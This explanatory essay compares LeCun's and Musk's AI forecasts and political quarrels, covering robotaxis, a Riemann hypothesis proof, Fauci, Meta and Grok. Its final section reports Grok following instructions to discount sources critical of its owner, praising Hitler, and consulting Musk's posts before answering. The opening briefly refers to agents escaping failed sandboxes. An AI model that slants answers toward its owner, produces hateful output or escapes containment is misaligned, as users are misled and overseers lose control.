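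LeCun may be right that better engineering would have stopped the agents. But in 2023 his reassurance depended on developers testing their systems properly in sandboxes, and in 2026 he was saying that leading developers had failed to build sandboxes that worked. His point that such accidents are preventable is reassuring only if developers actually prevent them. He is also calm because he thinks today's systems are far from human-level intelligence, but that reason depends on the strength of his case against Musk's forecasts.

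### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Tesla now runs robotaxis. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human supervisors, and had more than 1,300 vehicles by 2 December 2026. The fleet includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December. Tesla said the fleet had covered more than 10 million miles, but did not say whether that included miles driven with a supervisor.

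That is about one robotaxi for every 770 that Musk promised for 2020. A million robotaxis is again a target, in the $1 trillion pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, is well ahead of Tesla. In October 2026 Musk said that Tesla's race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, against Waymo's 406,000. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) found that the Waymo figure was a weekly average from the spring. Across the United States, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, while Tesla covered 558,000 in its best week.

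Waymo's record is also awkward for LeCun. Its cars have driven 271 million miles with no one at the wheel since 2020, so passengers were already riding in driverless cars when he wrote in March 2024 that there was no "fully autonomous, reliable self-driving". In later versions of the argument, such as a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he specifies Level 5, meaning a car that needs no driver anywhere. Waymo's cars and the Cybercab are Level 4, meaning they can drive themselves only in set areas or conditions. LeCun may have meant Level 5 from the start. Even so, his argument about what cars can do has weakened a good deal since 2024, though his argument about how fast they learn has not.

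Musk's other forecast dates have changed. Andhrajyothy (2026), an Indian news site, reports in Telugu that he once expected Level 5 Teslas in 2021, and that at Davos in January 2026 he forecast AI smarter than all of humanity for 2030. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Made | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
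| One million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed; Tesla has just over 1,300 |
| Level 5 Teslas | By 2021 | 2021 | Missed; the Cybercab is Level 4 |
| AI smarter than any single human | 13 March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed, though AI has since outdone mathematicians on a famous problem |
| AGI, as AI smarter than the smartest human | 8 April 2024 | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed, with the same qualification |
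| AI smarter than all humans combined | 13 March 2024 | 2029; Musk said 2030 in January 2026 | Not yet due |
| AI superhuman at anything digital | 31 August 2026 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| A 10% to 20% risk of catastrophe | By 2024 | No date | Events so far cannot settle it |

### What "smarter" means

Musk's AGI forecast looks most accurate if "smarter" means better at research mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for 167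 years without success.

By that measure Musk was about 11 months late, which is fairly close for a forecast that LeCun had treated as a joke. LeCun's remark about the cat has held up less well. A cat may well understand a room better than a language model does, but it is hard to argue that a cat reasons better than a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The results are different for paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, two months before Musk's first deadline, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This was a large improvement in about a year, but the model still fell short on more than half of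 the projects.

This test is in one way unfair to Musk, because no single human could complete all those projects either. The index is a better test of his August forecast, because "anything digital" covers the whole range. Marcus thinks the August forecast is the old one with the date moved from 2025 to 2027, and says Musk ignored his offers to bet a million dollars against each. The new version is easier to check. Marcus also wrote in early September that AI had solved roughly none of ten challenges he set in 2024, but that was before the Riemann proof.

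If "smarter" includes learning to drive in 20 hours, Musk's forecast has failed. Tesla's cars learned from millions of hours of driving. LeCun has repeatedly drawn this contrast. In *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), he asks why AI can win mathematical Olympiads but cannot teach itself to drive as a teenager does, and concludes that the field is "missing something big".

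LeCun is probably right that something is missing, but how much that matters depends on the task. Tesla can copy what one car has learned to every other car, while each teenager has to start from scratch, so a passenger has little reason to care how long the training took. Slow learning is a much bigger problem for a household robot, which would meet a new kitchen in every home and could not practise for a million hours in each. A system that learns slowly can still be very clever, just as many brilliant people never learn to drive.

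### The exchange of 22 November 2026

Two days after the proof came out, Musk wrote in a reply on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." He added, "Welcome to the Singularity." (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology improves so fast, partly because AI designs better AI, that people lose control of it.) Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* links the announcement to the Riemann proof. The wording comes from a story in The Ticker that srmanuel (2026) reposted on a forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*. In the same story, Musk welcomes people to the singularity over a claim that version 15 of Full Self-Driving was 25 times safer.

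Superintelligence usually means AI that beats the best humans in nearly every field, and even a great proof would show this in only one. Less than three months earlier, Musk had also forecast that AI would take until the end of 2027 to become superhuman at everything digital. Either he had brought that date forward by a year or he was using "super intelligence" to mean something narrower. In the October podcast, he had said that digital superintelligence would raise the world's output by only 20% to 30%, and that the much larger gains would require robots that can work in the physical world.

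LeCun replied by pointing to what AI could not do in the physical world. According to Andhrajyothy, he wrote that he had just learned that we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 self-driving cars, and that AI could not learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. He added that robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without any training, and that it was better not to bring up cats.

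## Musk's politics, conspiracy theories and Anthony Fauci

In his post of 2 June 2024, LeCun criticised Musk's politics more harshly than his forecasts. He wrote that Musk's positions on political issues, journalism and academia were wrong and "dangerous for democracy", and for civilisation and human welfare.

On journalism, LeCun argued that people cannot get reliable information without professional journalists and a free press, and that a democracy cannot work without reliable information. This is an argument against persuading millions of people to distrust the press as a whole, but not against criticising a particular newspaper, even harshly.

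LeCun also objected to Musk's description of himself as a "free speech absolutist". Lex Zard, in an essay for the Harvard Kennedy School, explains this as the view that platforms should tolerate all legal speech, and quotes Musk calling free speech "the bedrock of a functioning democracy". LeCun replied that a platform has to remove terrorist propaganda, child exploitation, hate speech and health disinformation, and that deciding what to remove involves a complicated trade-off, according to Global Village Space's *Yann LeCun Criticizes Elon Musk’s Treatment of Scientists*. Under Musk's rule, platforms would also remove child exploitation because it is illegal, so the two men differed over hate speech and health disinformation, most of which is legal in the United States.

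### Which conspiracy theories

LeCun added that Musk spread conspiracy theories when they served his interests, which LeCun thought unbecoming of a technological visionary. He did not name any of the theories.

In October 2022, three days after buying Twitter, Musk replied to a post by Hillary Clinton with a link to an article containing a baseless story about the hammer attack on Paul Pelosi, husband of the Speaker of the House. He later deleted the reply.

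That December, Musk attacked Yoel Roth, who had recently left as Twitter's head of safety. Mellor (2022), in *Elon Musk goes after Anthony Fauci and former Twitter head of safety*, reports that Musk posted an excerpt from Roth's doctoral dissertation about the gay dating app Grindr. Roth had argued that because teenagers use the app despite the age limit, its makers should consider how to keep them safe. Musk wrote that Roth seemed to be "arguing in favor of children being able to access adult internet services". The post was more a smear than a conspiracy theory, but Mellor points out that it echoed a baseless far-right claim that gay people groom children.

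It is harder to show that such posts served Musk's interests. In November 2022 Musk said that Twitter was losing $4 million a day, and by mid-December General Motors and Pfizer had paused their advertising, according to Zahn and Haslett (2022), in *Elon Musk tweet calling for Fauci to be prosecuted draws backlash, applause*. Musk had good commercial reasons to post less if he wanted those advertisers back. LeCun could document the posts, but he was guessing about the motive. The posts may have won Musk political allies, but he may also simply have believed what he shared.

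### Fauci and the demand for prosecution

Anthony Fauci directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for 38 years and advised Presidents Trump and Biden during the Covid-19 pandemic. Keywords' *Science*, an essay openly hostile to the American right, recounts that his critics blamed him for quarantines, masks, closed schools and the accompanying public spending. They also blamed him for research on bat coronaviruses that his institute had partly funded in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Many of them believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory there.

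On 11 December 2022 Musk wrote, "My pronouns are Prosecute/Fauci." The post got more than a million likes. When the astronaut Scott Kelly asked him not to mock vulnerable people, Musk replied that Fauci had "lied to Congress and funded gain-of-function research that killed millions of people". Gain-of-function research alters a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to find out how dangerous it could become.

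Musk's first accusation had some basis. Fauci had told senators in 2021 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), his institute's parent agency, had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. In May 2024 the NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that it had funded such research in the general sense of the term, but not under the narrower definition in government rules. Fauci said he had meant the narrower definition. If so, he was not lying, though his answer may have misled people.

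The accusation about millions of deaths needs much more evidence. It can be true only if the virus came from a laboratory, and from work that Fauci's institute had paid for. Nobody had shown either when Musk wrote his post.

Fauci's defenders also find fault with him. Your Local Epidemiologist, a public health newsletter, criticizes him for not being open enough about uncertainty, brushing off people's fears and not admitting his mistakes, none of which is a crime.

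### The exchange of 3 June

On 3 June 2024, the day after LeCun's long post, Fauci testified before the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic. It was his first public testimony since leaving the government. Republicans on the panel, who had long claimed that he lied about the origin of Covid-19, criticised him heavily.

Musk posted, "Why do Dems love Fauci so much." He also unfollowed LeCun, who guessed at the reason, writing, "Must have been my tweet in defense of Anthony Fauci." Musk gave no reason, and the list of objections from the day before could also have led him to unfollow LeCun. LeCun then added that Musk's call for Fauci to be "prosecuted and imprisoned" was "pretty high up on the scale of anti-science a–holery" (Newsio's spelling).

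Whether the call for prosecution was "anti-science" depends on the charge. Lying to Congress is a crime for scientists as for anyone else, and a person can want a court to examine Fauci's testimony without opposing science. But Musk also wanted to hold Fauci criminally responsible for a pandemic on the strength of an unproven theory about its origin. If officials could face trial on that basis, scientists would have good reason to stay out of public life. (President Biden pardoned Fauci in January 2025, before anyone had charged him.)

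Musk had a better argument about scientific authority than his joke about pronouns suggests. In late 2022 he announced that Twitter would be more relaxed about people questioning science, and said that following the science means questioning it, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Declares Dr. Fauci is Not a Scientist*. The behavioural scientist Gad Saad responded with a video mocking Fauci for treating criticism of himself as an affront to science. Musk replied that anyone who says "questioning them is questioning science itself" cannot be considered a scientist.

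That is close to LeCun's own argument for publishing, that researchers fool themselves when nobody challenges them. Moderators who delete "health disinformation" will also sometimes delete reasonable questions, and Musk could have cited LeCun's employer as an example. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped because the question had turned out to be more open than Facebook had assumed.

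But Musk's demand for a prosecution made it harder to have the open debate he wanted. Zahn and Haslett report that Rutgers University's School of Public Health left Twitter over the post, and that the virologist Angela Rasmussen said she was struggling to decide whether to stay. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist who asked Musk to take the post down, said he then faced many attacks. All three could have answered questions about Covid on the site.

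### The charge against Meta

LeCun was easy to accuse in return because he worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Marcus, who agreed with him about Musk's politics, thought LeCun often said things that were hard to explain except by the fact that Meta paid him. A user replied to LeCun's 2 June post that Meta's business model was to inflame and misinform people.

LeCun called that "just false". According to the Spanish edition of Benzinga (2024), he said researchers had discovered years earlier the side effects of simply maximising engagement, and that Meta had dealt with them. Engagement means clicks, comments and shares. A feed that maximises it tends to promote sensational headlines and show people only what they already agree with. As an example, LeCun said Facebook had completely overhauled its feed in 2017. He thought his critic was relying on outdated information.

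Karen Hao had investigated the same question for MIT Technology Review in March 2021, more than three years after that overhaul. She found that Facebook's leaders had "repeatedly weakened or halted many initiatives meant to clean up misinformation" because these would have reduced growth (quoted in The Next Web, 2021). LeCun said at the time that her article was full of factual errors and wrongly assumed bad intent.

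Hao's finding does not include a date for each of those initiatives, so some may have come before 2017. Facebook had changed its feed, as LeCun said, but documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked later in 2021 are harder for him to explain. They show that the new version had some of the same faults. Facebook changed the feed in January 2018 to favour posts that people commented on and shared with friends, and its own researchers warned that this was rewarding outrage and that misinformation was especially common among reshared posts.

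LeCun was more candid in 2021 about Myanmar, where the authorities had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. He said the company had removed fake accounts, hired Burmese-speaking moderators and built software to detect hate speech, but "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things from happening". That admission supports his 2024 statement that moderation is difficult, and makes it less plausible that the company had dealt with its problems years earlier.

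Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Some internal documents suggested that managers worried about how abruptly removing these advertisements would affect the company's business projections. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that many of the advertisements broke no rules, according to Newsio. The report makes it harder to dismiss the idea that Meta profits from deception, though it has little to do with how Facebook ranks posts.

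Meta's conduct doesn't make LeCun wrong about Musk, though it does make him a poor witness on Meta. Musk's critics also object to what he writes himself, whereas Meta's critics object to what its software promotes. In January 2025, while LeCun still worked there, Meta moved towards Musk's position when Zuckerberg announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add corrections to posts, as X does.

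### Later exchanges

The two men argued about politics again during the presidential campaign in autumn 2024. After the commentator Ben Shapiro criticised the research methods of The New York Times, Musk wrote that the newspaper was "a threat to our democracy". LeCun replied, "Objectively, you are the biggest threat to democracy in America today." Al-Sibai reports in *Godfather of AI Blasts Elon Musk* that LeCun called Musk an oligarch who had "bought himself a huge megaphone" to support a would-be dictator and discredit the press, scientists and the electoral process.

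LeCun had a stronger case by then than in June. *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower* (Cuenca and Caro, 2024), a critical study of Musk's ideology, notes that Musk, who used to vote for Democrats, was now funding Donald Trump's campaign. He also owned the site where he was campaigning. LeCun could therefore object to how Musk used his money and his company, not only to his opinions. The word "objectively" is still too strong, since nobody has a way of ranking threats to democracy.

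In early 2025 Musk was leading the Trump administration's drive to cut federal spending. The administration laid off staff at the NIH and the National Science Foundation, which pay for much of the country's academic research, and proposed cutting their budgets. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that the United States "seems set on destroying its public research funding system" and that many scientists there were looking for a "Plan B", Fortune (2025) reported. In the lines Fortune quoted, he criticized government policy without mentioning Musk. When the two clashed in 2026, they argued about xAI's staff and business and then about superintelligence.

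Musk describes his politics differently from LeCun. On 18 November 2026 he told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that he was "ideologically quite moderate", saw good and bad in both parties, and was not "MAGA" if that meant blind adherence to Republican policies. He asked Sorkin to name an extreme view he held. Sorkin mentioned immigration in Europe, and Musk said he did not think his views on it were extreme. Molloy (2026), in *Elon Musk Isn’t "MAGA"?*, wrote that she could think of a few extreme views Musk held.

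### Whether the owner's posts tell us about the AI

LeCun brought up Musk's posts because xAI was promising a rigorous pursuit of the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". SiliconANGLE noted that Musk's admirers see him as a truth seeker and an opponent of "woke" opinion. LeCun argued that people should judge xAI's promise by what its owner says in public.

LeCun deplored Musk's posts but praised the cars and rockets his companies made, which counts against a general version of this argument. But a rocket built on wishful thinking will probably blow up, and engineers will find out why. A chatbot that gives a slanted account of the pandemic does not fail so obviously, and some users will prefer it. Musk's posts are therefore weak evidence of how well Grok does mathematics or writes code, where tests catch mistakes. They are more relevant to how it answers the disputed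 political questions he posts about.

Grok's behaviour in 2025 partly supported LeCun on those questions. In February users discovered that xAI had instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company withdrew it. In July xAI instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and it then praised Hitler in public replies. xAI apologised and removed the instruction. Offending someone does not make a claim more likely to be true, so a developer who wants the truth "without regard to" political correctness should not reward a model for defying political correctness either.

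The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions.

Grok's answers have also contradicted Musk many times. In 2024 its output included statements that he was one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X, which would be unlikely if it simply reproduced his opinions. Asking Grok questions and checking its answers gives better evidence of how truthful it is than anything Musk posts, though his posts are useful for choosing the questions.
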